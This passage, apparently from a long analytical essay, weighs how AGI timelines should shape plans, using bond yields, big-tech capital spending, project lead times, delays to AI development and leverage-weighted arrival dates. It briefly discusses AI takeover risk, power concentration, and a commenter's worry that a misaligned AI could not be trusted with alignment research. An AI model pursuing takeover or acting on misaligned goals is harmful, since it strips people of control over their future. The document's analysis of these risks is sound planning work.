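### Whether anyone can profit from being right

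Chow and colleagues' inference depends on investors having a reason to act on their beliefs. One objection is that, as with the bets discussed earlier, winnings would be worthless after extinction and might be worthless after abundance too, so prices might not reflect AGI even if some investors knew it was close.

They answer that the profit comes earlier, when other investors change their minds. Suppose someone borrows a thirty-year inflation-linked bond that pays out only at maturity, sells it at a yield of 2.75%, and keeps the proceeds in an account that also earns 2.75%. If the yield rises to 4.75% within five years, they can buy the bond back and gain 45% of the original sale price. If the yield doesn't change they make nothing, and if it falls to 1.75% they lose 33%. The trade is therefore a bet on when the market will become convinced, so someone who expects AGI to surprise everyone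 has little reason to make it.

Interest rates can also rise without anyone making a clever trade, because ordinary savers who expected AGI to make them rich or kill them would save less. This works if most savers hold that belief, but not if only a few do. Suppose investors with 5% of all wealth see a 50% chance that money becomes worthless within ten years, and everyone else sees no chance. If prices reflect the wealth-weighted average belief, as Chow and colleagues suggest they roughly do, the probability implied by prices is 2.5%. That adds about 0.25 percentage points to a ten-year yield, which is too little to notice. Savers may also disregard futures in which saving is pointless, as the doctor did when he saved for a slow AGI that he thought unlikely.

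Given this objection, low interest rates are good evidence that most wealth doesn't belong to people who expect explosive growth or extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that no well-informed minority expects either.

### What capital spending implies

The companies building AI have more information than most bondholders, and they use it to decide how much to build. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much growth these companies must expect.

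The five spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 come to about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They assume that the companies don't knowingly invest at a loss, and that the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to how productive the AI sector is. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, spending of $155 billion was enough to maintain a stock of about $620 billion. Let x be the factor by which productivity, and so the desired stock, has risen. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 the companies must replace the first year's wear, enlarge the stock, then maintain the larger stock for three years:

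total spending / 620 = 0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x

Total spending for those years is $2,452 billion, which gives x ≈ 2.7. To justify their spending, the companies must believe that the AI sector has become, or is becoming, about 2.7 times as productive. Because the sector was only about 3% of the economy, this alone would add roughly 5% to GDP by 2030. That is still far more than the productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates based on which tasks AI can do.

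The 2027 figure is 44% of the total, and no company has issued formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, x would be 2.4, so the result depends less on that figure than on the assumption that managers are right. Wachter and Wachter discuss the possibility of a bubble like the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, and of a race in which each company overspends because it hopes to take the whole market. They also calculate x for each company separately and get values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company is therefore betting on a large increase, but the five are competing for the same customers and can't all succeed.

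Wachter and Wachter get larger growth by assuming a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | GDP added by AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 58% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the table's 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, rather than inferring it from spending, and they cite Metaculus and a survey of AI researchers in support. A planner whose mixture already includes those forecasts would count them twice by adding the table's probabilities. A boom could also happen without AGI, since companies could earn back their investment from software that helps programmers but never replaces them.

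From share prices, they infer a 4% chance of a boom in each year after 2030. An American dividend yield of about 1% and a required return of about 8% imply that investors expect dividends to grow by 7% a year. Booms of this size would produce that growth if one happened about every 25 years. The required return includes an assumed 5% premium for the risk of owning shares. With a 4% premium, the yearly chance falls to 3.3%.

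Their results also weaken the argument from low interest rates. With a risk aversion of 3, these expectations raise the safe rate by only about half a percentage point, even in the version where AI comes to dominate the economy. Because a boom is uncertain, cautious people still want safe savings in case it doesn't happen. Large spending on AI and ordinary bond yields can therefore both be reasonable.

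### How far prices should move a planner

Market prices can lower a planner's probability of near-term explosive growth or extinction, but how far depends on how well the planner thinks markets would have anticipated either one. Suppose a planner gives a 25% chance to one of those outcomes within ten years, and thinks real interest rates as low as today's are 90% likely if neither is coming. If the planner thinks such low rates are only 10% likely when one is coming, Bayes' rule cuts the 25% to 4%. If the planner instead puts that likelihood at 60%, because investors could easily miss what is coming or rates might not rise anyway, the probability falls only to 18%. Economists disagree even about whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates, so the smaller update is easier to defend.

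The update applies only to those outcomes. If firms were slow to adopt AI, it could match people at almost all cognitive work for years before growth reached 30%, and long-term yields would hardly change. So a planner whose deadline is the arrival of AGI should adjust less than one whose deadline is explosive economic growth.

Prices also partly reflect evidence the planner already has, because traders read the same forecasts and benchmark results. Price data go out of date quickly. Halperin's 2.75% and the event study both predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so neither reflects investors' response to it.

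Capital spending is more useful as an input to forecasts than as a forecast. The trend methods described earlier depend on how fast computing power grows, and companies' orders and leases indicate this fairly well for the next year or two. If the five companies cut their spending plans for 2027, a planner would have reason to expect slower progress, whatever the managers believed about AGI.

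## Lead times and what can be finished before AGI arrives

A planner who is unsure how long a plan will take can replace S(L) in the c/b rule with the survival probability averaged over the possible completion dates. Let g(t) be the probability density that the plan takes t years once it starts, and let s be the number of years until it starts. If the completion time and AGI's arrival date are independent, then:

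P(plan finishes before AGI) = ∫ g(t) × S(s + t) dt, taken over all t from 0 upwards

Suppose a team promises results in three years. It has a 50% chance of finishing on time, a 30% chance of taking six years and a 20% chance of taking fifteen. Under the constant 10% hazard, S is 0.73 at three years, 0.53 at six and 0.21 at fifteen, so the chance of finishing before AGI is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.21, or about 57%. A funder who assumed the team would finish on time would estimate 73%.

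Using the average completion time, 6.3 years, gives 51%, which is too low. In other cases, using the average gives a probability that is too high. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly seven years, the team would appear sure to finish in time, when it would have a 20% chance of being late.

### Steps that more people can't shorten

Money and staff shorten some parts of a plan and not others. If a project has W person-years of work that people can share out, plus steps that take m years however many people help, a team of n people needs roughly:

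lead time = m + W/n

Here m is the minimum lead time. The table uses m = 3 years, W = 60 person-years and a 10% yearly hazard.

| People | Lead time | Chance of finishing before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 years | 39% |
| 20 | 6 years | 53% |
| 60 | 4 years | 66% |
| No limit | 3 years | 73% |

The first ten extra people add 14 percentage points to the chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and the next forty add 13. For a team of 20, cutting a year from the fixed steps would help as much as hiring ten more people. For a team of 60, it would help as much as hiring an unlimited number. Real projects do worse than the formula predicts because new staff need training and large teams spend more time coordinating.

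Soares' *A note about differential technological development* uses the example of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Suppose the problem needs 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four blocks that can run at the same time but each take 25 years, whatever the budget. If AGI is 26 years away, the project has one year to spare. Research that brings AGI two years closer would then prevent the project from finishing in time, even if it also completed all 900 of the divisible person-years. Soares uses this to argue against safety research that also advances AI capabilities.

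His conclusion is so stark because he assumes a fixed date for AGI. If AGI instead has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, a 25-year project has a 28% chance of finishing first, and a two-year delay cuts that to 25%. A large gain elsewhere could outweigh that loss.

Whether alignment takes at least 25 years is a separate question. Soares thinks theoretical work is the most serial, since it might take a new generation of researchers to see the problem differently. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide among researchers. One reader objected that engineering parallelises well, citing rapid technical progress in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that a large workforce will help only once someone has worked out what to build.

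Ord considered the same issue in a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, where he called it "serial depth" and compared it to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. He was less sure of it than of his other reasons for starting work early, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also warned that very early research often addresses the wrong problem. To establish a minimum lead time, a planner should therefore identify which steps have to wait for which others, because the general claim that research takes decades is not enough.

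### A plan that takes forty years

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) applies the integral to an extreme case. The plan is to develop a method for amplifying human intelligence, then have the amplified people solve alignment. They have no chance of succeeding in the first 20 years after the method exists. They then go through ten successive research stages that average two years each, so the whole plan takes 40 years on average. Until the plan is finished, Benson-Tilsen assumes a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and destroys the world.

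Each stage varies in length independently, and the total of the ten follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution. With a constant hazard the integral then has a simple solution:

P(finish first) = 0.95^(s + 20) × [1 / (1 + 2λ)]^10, where λ = −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.0513

The last factor is about 0.377. Starting in five years gives 0.95^25 × 0.377, or 10.4%, and starting in ten gives 8.1%. The gain from starting five years earlier is 0.0236, which Benson-Tilsen reports as 0.023. His shortcut, which works for any distribution, is to multiply the number of years saved by the yearly probability that AGI arrives around the time the plan would finish. That probability is about 0.45% a year between years 45 and 50, which gives a gain of 2.2 percentage points.

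The next table keeps the ten stages and changes only the minimum.

| Years before the first stage | Start in 5 years | Start in 10 years | Gain from the earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.1% | 22.5% | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 17.4% | 13.5% | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 10.4% | 8.1% | 2.4 points |
| 30 | 6.3% | 4.8% | 1.4 points |

Starting five years sooner multiplies the chance by 1.29 in every row, and so does taking five years off the minimum. Quick plans have a higher chance to begin with, so an early start adds more percentage points to them than to slow ones.

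Earlier AGI also makes it less urgent to start a very slow plan. With a 3% yearly hazard, starting in five years instead of ten adds 3.7 percentage points to the plan's chance of finishing before AGI arrives. With a 10% hazard, it adds only 0.4 points, because even the earlier start has only about a 1% chance of finishing in time. Someone who expects AGI soon has good reason to hurry, but mostly on plans that could plausibly be finished in time.

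Benson-Tilsen calls his model arguably optimistic, because in his model the amplified researchers are almost certain to succeed within 50 years if AGI doesn't arrive first. He says the results need scaling down for the chance that the researchers never succeed and that AGI wouldn't have destroyed the world. The assumption that AGI and the plan proceed independently is also doubtful, because AI that speeds up research would speed up both.

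### How much a long lead time costs

After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, Ord had thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Under his own probability distribution for AGI's arrival, a book that takes him five years has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so in Forethought he concludes that it keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it.

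The discount matters only if another plan is nearly as good. A slow plan beats a fast one when:

value of slow plan / value of fast plan > S(fast lead time) / S(slow lead time)

To be worth choosing over something that pays off immediately, Ord's book needs to be 1.25 times as valuable. A plan that takes 12 years, his median for transformative AI, needs to be twice as valuable. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, a seven-year plan needs to be 2.7 times as valuable. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

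That guess isn't based on data, and his examples are all successes. He and William MacAskill founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009, and over 10,000 people have since joined. Few long projects do so well, and a fair comparison would include the ones that failed.

The 80% is also a little too high, because it includes the book's full value as soon as the book has had time to take effect. A book published just before AGI will have few readers before it arrives. Suppose the book's benefits are spread equally over ten years, starting in year five, and stop when AGI arrives. Under the 10% hazard, the book keeps 38% of its value, compared with 59% if all the benefit came in year five. Planners whose projects pay off gradually should apply S to each year's benefit separately.

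### How long laws, factories and doctorates take

Public dates for completed projects are a useful check on optimistic schedules. The last column of the table again assumes a 10% yearly hazard, counted from the day the work began.

| Plan | Start | Effect | Years | Chance of taking effect before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 | 90% |
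| EU AI Act, first bans | Proposal, April 2021 | February 2025 | 3.8 | 67% |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona | Announcement, May 2020 | Volume production, late 2024 | 4.6 | 62% |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk duties | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026, on the original schedule | 5.3 | 57% |
| American doctorate | Enrolment | Degree | About 6 | 53% |

The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, so their lead time is longer. Colorado also postponed its AI law, which the governor signed in May 2024 and was due to start in February 2026. The completion density g(t) needs a long tail to account for delays like these.

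California passed SB 53 within a year, but the lead time was nearly two years counting from SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Much of the argument had already taken place by the time SB 53 began. The example suggests that preparation can shorten the work that remains when a government decides to act. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that their preferred way of slowing AI would be impossible to carry out later unless the government starts preparing now, for example by developing technology to verify agreements.

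According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI companies to agree on voluntary standards while governments work on laws, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. A voluntary standard has a shorter lead time than a law, but a company can also abandon it more quickly, so a planner should lower its benefit b accordingly.

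### When the deadline comes before AGI

If Kokotajlo's point of no return comes d years before AGI, a plan to reduce the risk has to finish by then, so a plan that takes L years has a chance of S(L + d) of finishing in time, instead of S(L). Under the 10% annual hazard, d = 2 lowers a five-year plan's chance from 59% to 48%.

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest a d of about 18 months, which is how long the project expects it to take, at full speed, to get from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If developers must adopt a safety technique before that period begins, the time available to finish it is about 18 months shorter than the time until AGI. A technique that would still help if adopted partway through has more time. In a calibration by the economist Li Gan, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of those 18, when capabilities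 advance fastest.

TheZvi considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, and says a plan that assumes more time than that is not good. He also rejects plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback if it doesn't. Both requirements are sensible for a whole society's preparations but too strict for a single project. A project that needs five years can be well worth doing if other people are preparing for 2027.

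### Delaying AGI

A planner who can't shorten a plan may be able to help postpone AGI. Under a constant hazard h, shifting the whole distribution of arrival dates d years later multiplies the chance of finishing before AGI arrives by 1/(1 − h)^d, for any plan that takes at least d years. In Benson-Tilsen's model, a two-year delay multiplies it by 1.11. For a plan that starts in five years, the chance rises from 10.4% to 11.6%. Starting the plan two years sooner would raise it by the same amount, but a delay also helps every other unfinished plan.

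A delay in AGI's arrival helps most with plans that would finish when AGI is most likely to arrive. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that AGI would arrive during the presidential term from 2029 to 2033, or about 9% a year. On those numbers, a two-year delay would add 17 or 18 percentage points to the chance that a plan finishing in early 2031 is done before AGI arrives, and about 6.5 points for a plan finishing in early 2035.

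Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes that slowing down could give companies "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks this would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment. He saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. On this view, a year gained now is worth far more than a year gained then. Someone who agrees with Soares that theory is the bottleneck would see less difference between them, since theorists could have used either.

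The measures Amodei has proposed so far would gain less than a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable and asks for speed limits instead. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of how long such rules would delay two milestones.

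| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the same model, holding back one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

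With a 10% yearly hazard, a five-month delay in AGI's arrival multiplies a plan's chance of finishing first by only 1.04. With a 50% yearly hazard, roughly what the AI Futures forecast for 2027 implies, the same delay multiplies it by 1.33. So a delay of a few months matters most to people who expect AGI very soon and have plans that are nearly ready.

How much extra time is enough depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a scenario in which a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe but delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival country can't catch up. Full-speed development would take 18 months, so the deadline is 30 months. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. At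 the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the company's computing power goes to safety. The minimum lead time is therefore about 17 months, which is within the deadline. If safety research is half as productive, the minimum is 34 months, and the regulator can't meet both the risk cap and the deadline.

In Gan's model, when safety research is just productive enough for the preferred policy, that policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement and the 8% depends on it, so neither is a measured risk. The model's more useful result is that the benefit of a delay depends on what people achieve during it. A slowdown without safety progress can even increase the danger, because society spends longer using risky systems.

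Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They doubt that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small without a pause. His company would lose revenue in a long pause, which is a reason for caution about his view, but he also has better access to current models than his critics do. They disagree mostly about Gan's unmeasured quantity.

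Competition limits how much delay is possible. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing companies take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. Halving the computing power for capability research adds only about four months, because total computing power keeps growing. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

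ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. A two-year American delay would be longer than either lead, but it would also leave China with less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down more than people usually assume without losing its lead.

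Delay can also lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that everyone alive is already due to die within decades, the old and gravely ill much sooner, and that superintelligence might save some of them. A planner who values delay only for improving a plan's chance of success ignores these deaths.

### Leaving unfinished research to AI

This section has so far treated a plan as a failure if AGI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that unfinished research can still be useful. AI systems that can do research will need direction, which an incomplete human research programme can provide. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter. Nesov therefore thinks that even theoretical work with no hope of practical use for decades can be worth doing if AGI is close.

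In the rule for plans, this is the value a that a project keeps if AGI arrives first. It should include only what the human researchers' work adds to the AI's chance of success, not everything the AI achieves. Suppose a 15-year programme has a 21% chance of finishing before AGI arrives under the 10% hazard. In the other 79% of cases, suppose AI has a 15% chance of solving the problem in time without the researchers' notes and a 20% chance with them. The notes then add 0.79 × 0.05, or about 4 percentage points, to the overall chance of success.

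Several people who replied to Nesov doubted that the gain would be even that large. One guessed that short timelines make long-term research about a tenth as useful, because it takes time away from work on current systems or policy. The same person worried that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI, and that researchers might like Nesov's argument because it lets them continue their current work. Another said the AI would be misaligned and that nobody should trust it with the research. This last objection is the most serious, because people would need to finish alignment research before they could trust the AI. It applies less to research whose results humans can easily check, such as a formal proof.

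Someone also has to run the research. If AI companies keep their best systems and most of their computing power for their own projects, a programme that their leaders don't respect may never be run. One reply was that outside researchers can already use models close to the best available, and that only one company needs to keep selling access. But if progress speeds up, three-month-old models could be far behind, and companies may stop selling systems that are useful for cyberattacks. Researchers who are counting on a handover should therefore find out who would run the research.

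AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up capability research too. Suppose a safety programme needs six more years and AGI is five years away. If AI doubles the pace of both, the programme will take three years and AGI will arrive in two and a half, so the programme will still be late. It can finish in time only if AI speeds up the programme more than it speeds up AI development. This is harder when steps must be done one after another. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how limits on parallel work could slow automated research, though each AI researcher might also become more capable much faster than a human could.

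The case for starting now is strongest when AI can't speed up the slowest part of the work. One participant gave the example of ageing research, which depends on following people for many years. Data collected now will be useful later, and no future system can go back and collect it. Defining a problem clearly and finding ways to check proposed solutions are also worth starting early, because an AI would need both before anyone could rely on its answer. Work that is mostly routine engineering can often wait, since AI is likely to make it much cheaper.

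## Weighting arrival years by how much a planner can change

S(L) gives the chance that a plan will be ready before AGI arrives, but not how much good the plan will then do. The amount of good can differ more between arrival dates than the probabilities do. If AGI arrives in two years, few people will have prepared for it, so one additional capable person could matter a great deal. If it arrives in twenty, thousands of others may already have worked on the same problem.

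Leverage is how much a given amount of a planner's effort improves the outcome if AGI arrives at a given date. The expected value of effort aimed at one date is the probability of that date times the leverage there. Rescaling these products so that they sum to one gives the leverage-weighted distribution:

weight(t) = P(t) × leverage(t) / sum over all dates s of P(s) × leverage(s)

Suppose a planner gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A month spent on emergency measures cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points if AGI arrives in that period, and a month spent on slower work cuts it by 0.05 points if AGI arrives later. The expected reductions are 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 points and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 points, so the next month should go to emergency measures even though later arrival is four times as likely. In proportion to these reductions, early arrival gets 60% of the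 weight and later arrival gets 40%. How many months each kind of work should get in total also depends on how quickly its returns diminish.

### A guide to effort, not a forecast

The planner in this example still believes that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If they tell a colleague the chance is 60%, and the colleague applies the same leverage again, the weight on early arrival rises to 90%. Anyone who pooled that 60% with other forecasts would also be mixing in the planner's view of where their own work is useful.

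Planners can mislead themselves in the same way. The c/b rule requires a real survival probability. Someone who mistakes the weights for beliefs would set S(5) at 0.4 instead of 0.8 and give up the five-year book that the rule favoured earlier. They might also cut their pension contributions, although their leverage over AI risk has nothing to do with whether they will need a pension.

The same problem arose with Mr Smith's bets, where an observer could see only the product of probability and value. A planner who knows both numbers should write them down separately, because two people with identical beliefs about AI can still weight the years differently.

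### Whether to take a master's degree

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post by Levin in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applies the method to a master's degree in public policy. Levin replaces arrival probabilities with "decision importance", the share of the important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Some of these decisions come before AGI, and others, such as what to use it for, come after. His shares come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and they fall later than the dates when Levin, following Greenblatt, expects AI to automate AI research.

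| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Leverage-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The degree takes up 2027 and 2028. It then makes the graduate 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it makes no difference. If the student plans on a single arrival date at the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, because five years at 1.4 times the impact equal seven ordinary years. With a distribution of arrival dates, Levin finds that the degree is barely the better choice.

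If the years are weighted by decision importance, a student who chooses the degree gives up the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, which is 18, so the degree is ahead by 3 points. If the years are weighted by the leverage figures, the loss triples to 45 and the gain is still 18, so the student should take a job immediately.

The conclusion reverts if early leverage falls below 18/15, or 1.2. Leverage after 2036 doesn't affect the conclusion, because Levin assumes the degree has stopped mattering by then. The next table shows how the 1.2 threshold changes when one of his other assumptions changes.

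| Change to the example | Early leverage below which the degree wins |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| The degree adds 30% instead of 40% | 0.9 |
| The degree adds 60% | 1.8 |
| A fifth of the pre-2029 importance falls before the course starts | 1.5 |
| The degree still helps after 2036, where leverage is 1/3 | 1.6 |
| The degree still helps after 2036, where leverage is 1 | 2.3 |
| Without the degree, the newcomer is half as effective in 2027–2028 as later | 2.4 |

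None of these changes alone raises the threshold to Levin's 3, but two together can. If the newcomer is half as effective at first and the degree still helps after 2036 at a leverage of 1/3, the threshold is 3.1 and getting the degree is the better choice. Both assumptions are plausible for a 22-year-old.

The evidence for the multipliers is weak. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may be "totally wrong", though he finds the arguments for higher and lower ratios about equally good. Also, his reasons for the 3 concern worlds where AGI arrives soon, but the 15% counts every important decision before 2029, including those in worlds where AGI arrives much later. If the multiplier is lower in those worlds, the average multiplier for the period is below 3.

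Levin is on leave from his own master's degree and will probably not go back, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. He describes a degree as a fairly flexible investment that turns out well if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029. He is also unsure whether people working on AI safety, as a group, divide their effort very differently from his weights.

A person's opportunities can matter more than any of these multipliers, since their best option may be several times better than their second best. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord therefore rejects the advice that everyone should work on early-arrival scenarios, though he accepts that such work has special advantages.

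### Reasons to give early arrival more weight

Levin credits his case for a high early multiplier to Greenblatt, who made it in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*. Part of the case is that the problem is more neglected if AGI arrives early. If AGI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem, and existing projects will have had time to produce results, so one more person adds less.

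Early dates also deserve more weight because the circumstances are easier to predict. Someone preparing for AGI in 2028 can make a good guess at which companies will build it, what methods they will use and who will be in government. These things are much harder to guess for 2045, so someone preparing for that date may spend years on a problem that turns out to take a different form. Greenblatt adds that people think more clearly about concrete, nearby situations.

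He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain more useful if AGI is late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AGI is early. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that preparing for an early date keeps more options open, because people have time to change plans if the date passes. People who prepared for a late date may not have that time if AGI comes early. He allows for exceptions such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. Some work aimed at early arrival can also do lasting harm. If a company builds frontier AI because it expects AGI soon and wants a careful developer to get there first, it may bring AGI closer for everyone.

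Greenblatt's remaining argument is that early arrival is riskier and that most work achieves more where the risk is higher. He notes that this depends on his views about the size of the risk. To see why in a simple model, suppose the chance of a good outcome, s, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people put in more effort. A little extra effort then raises s in proportion to s × (1 − s), which is largest when success and failure are equally likely and small when either is nearly certain.

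| | Chance of success if AGI is early | Chance of success if AGI is late | Leverage, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 98% | 8 to 1 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 20% | 1 to 8 |

The optimist and the pessimist both think early arrival is more dangerous, but the optimist should concentrate on early dates and the pessimist on late ones. Delaney calls the optimist's argument "firefighting" and the pessimist's "playing to your outs", a card player's term for playing for the few draws that could still win. So a planner can't decide whether to give more weight to early or late dates without first estimating the chance of success at each date.

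### Reasons to give later arrival more weight

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill respond to the case for giving early arrival dates more weight. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Their first reply is that resources grow. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. According to a footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, this range comes from estimates for roughly 2015 to 2021. Eight years of such growth would multiply resources by between 2.1 and 6. Taylor and MacAskill accept that a movement can also shrink or drift from its goals. Growth rates from a small community's early years also may not continue.

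This growth supports both sides of the argument. A community deciding when to use its money and people can do more later, once it has grown, but an individual's contribution matters less as many colleagues join. A planner should therefore be clear about whose leverage they are estimating.

The second reply is that people will understand the threats better with more time. Researchers have studied some of them in depth only in the last few years, such as the possibility that a small group uses AI to seize power. Another eight to eighteen years of work might reveal much better ways to help. But outsiders will learn more too, which again leaves less for any one person to add.

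Delaney gives three further reasons. First, many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. This is the same assumption about newcomers that raised Levin's threshold from 1.2 to 2.4. Second, some work succeeds only through a long series of steps. Third, a planner who thinks the current American administration is unlikely to listen may do better by preparing for a later one.

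Delaney finds the reasons for early dates somewhat stronger overall and suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", the date by which a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. In Levin's terms, this corresponds to an early leverage of about 1.9, which moves the median of the weighted distribution to the 30th percentile of the unweighted one. Levin's leverage of 3 moves it to about the 22nd. Both figures assume that importance is spread evenly within each period and that the other multipliers stay the same. At 1.9, skipping the degree is still the better choice for the student, but by a much smaller margin.

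Delaney calls his percentile simplistic, since in theory a planner should consider every date. He also thinks people with the same beliefs should specialise differently, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates.

### The value of the future if people keep control

Taylor and MacAskill's most original reply concerns what happens after humanity avoids an AI takeover. Preventing one is worth more if the future that follows is better:

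value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

They estimated the second factor separately for each date. Each estimate is the product of four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, ruins the future, that enough of the people with power have good values, and that they reason well and cooperate. Taylor's figures for 2027 are 0.76, 0.97, 0.57 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.21.

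| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both rank 2035 above 2027 and 2045. If AGI arrives in 2027, AI might improve so suddenly that a few people could seize power before anyone responded. Taylor guesses that if the United States gains a dominant lead, the risk of a coup there is 22% in the 2027 case and 10% in the 2035 case. If AGI arrives in 2045, they worry more about China. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States wins the race to AGI at 95% for 2027 and 50% for 2045, and both think extreme concentration of power is more likely if China leads.

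MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he is more demanding about values. He gives a 16% chance that people with good enough values hold power in the 2027 case, where Taylor gives 57%. This difference has a smaller effect on leverage, which depends on the ratio between the value of averting a takeover in one year and in another. Averting a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's. Leaving aside how likely each arrival year is, someone should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more in 2027 than in 2035.

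Applied roughly to Levin's example, these ratios cut an early leverage of 3 to 2.3 or 1.9, so the degree still loses.

Taylor and MacAskill give different advice to different people:

- Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately probably clear the 29–54% bar, and should concentrate on early arrival.
- Funders should look closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and a slower transition might let them hire human-level AI systems to do the work.
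- People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively concentrate on dates more than ten years away. Their work pays off only if humanity avoids a takeover, which the two authors think is more likely if AGI comes later.

Greenblatt finds the last point the most appealing objection to his view. He doubts that a large share of effort should go to improving the future in this way, and he also doubts that such work has more leverage at later dates, but he is very uncertain about both.

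The authors have serious doubts about their numbers. Taylor describes several of hers as "illegible guesses". Both had expected later dates to score higher until they considered China's growing influence, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They care more about the idea of including the value of the future than about the figures. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75% but doesn't change the order.

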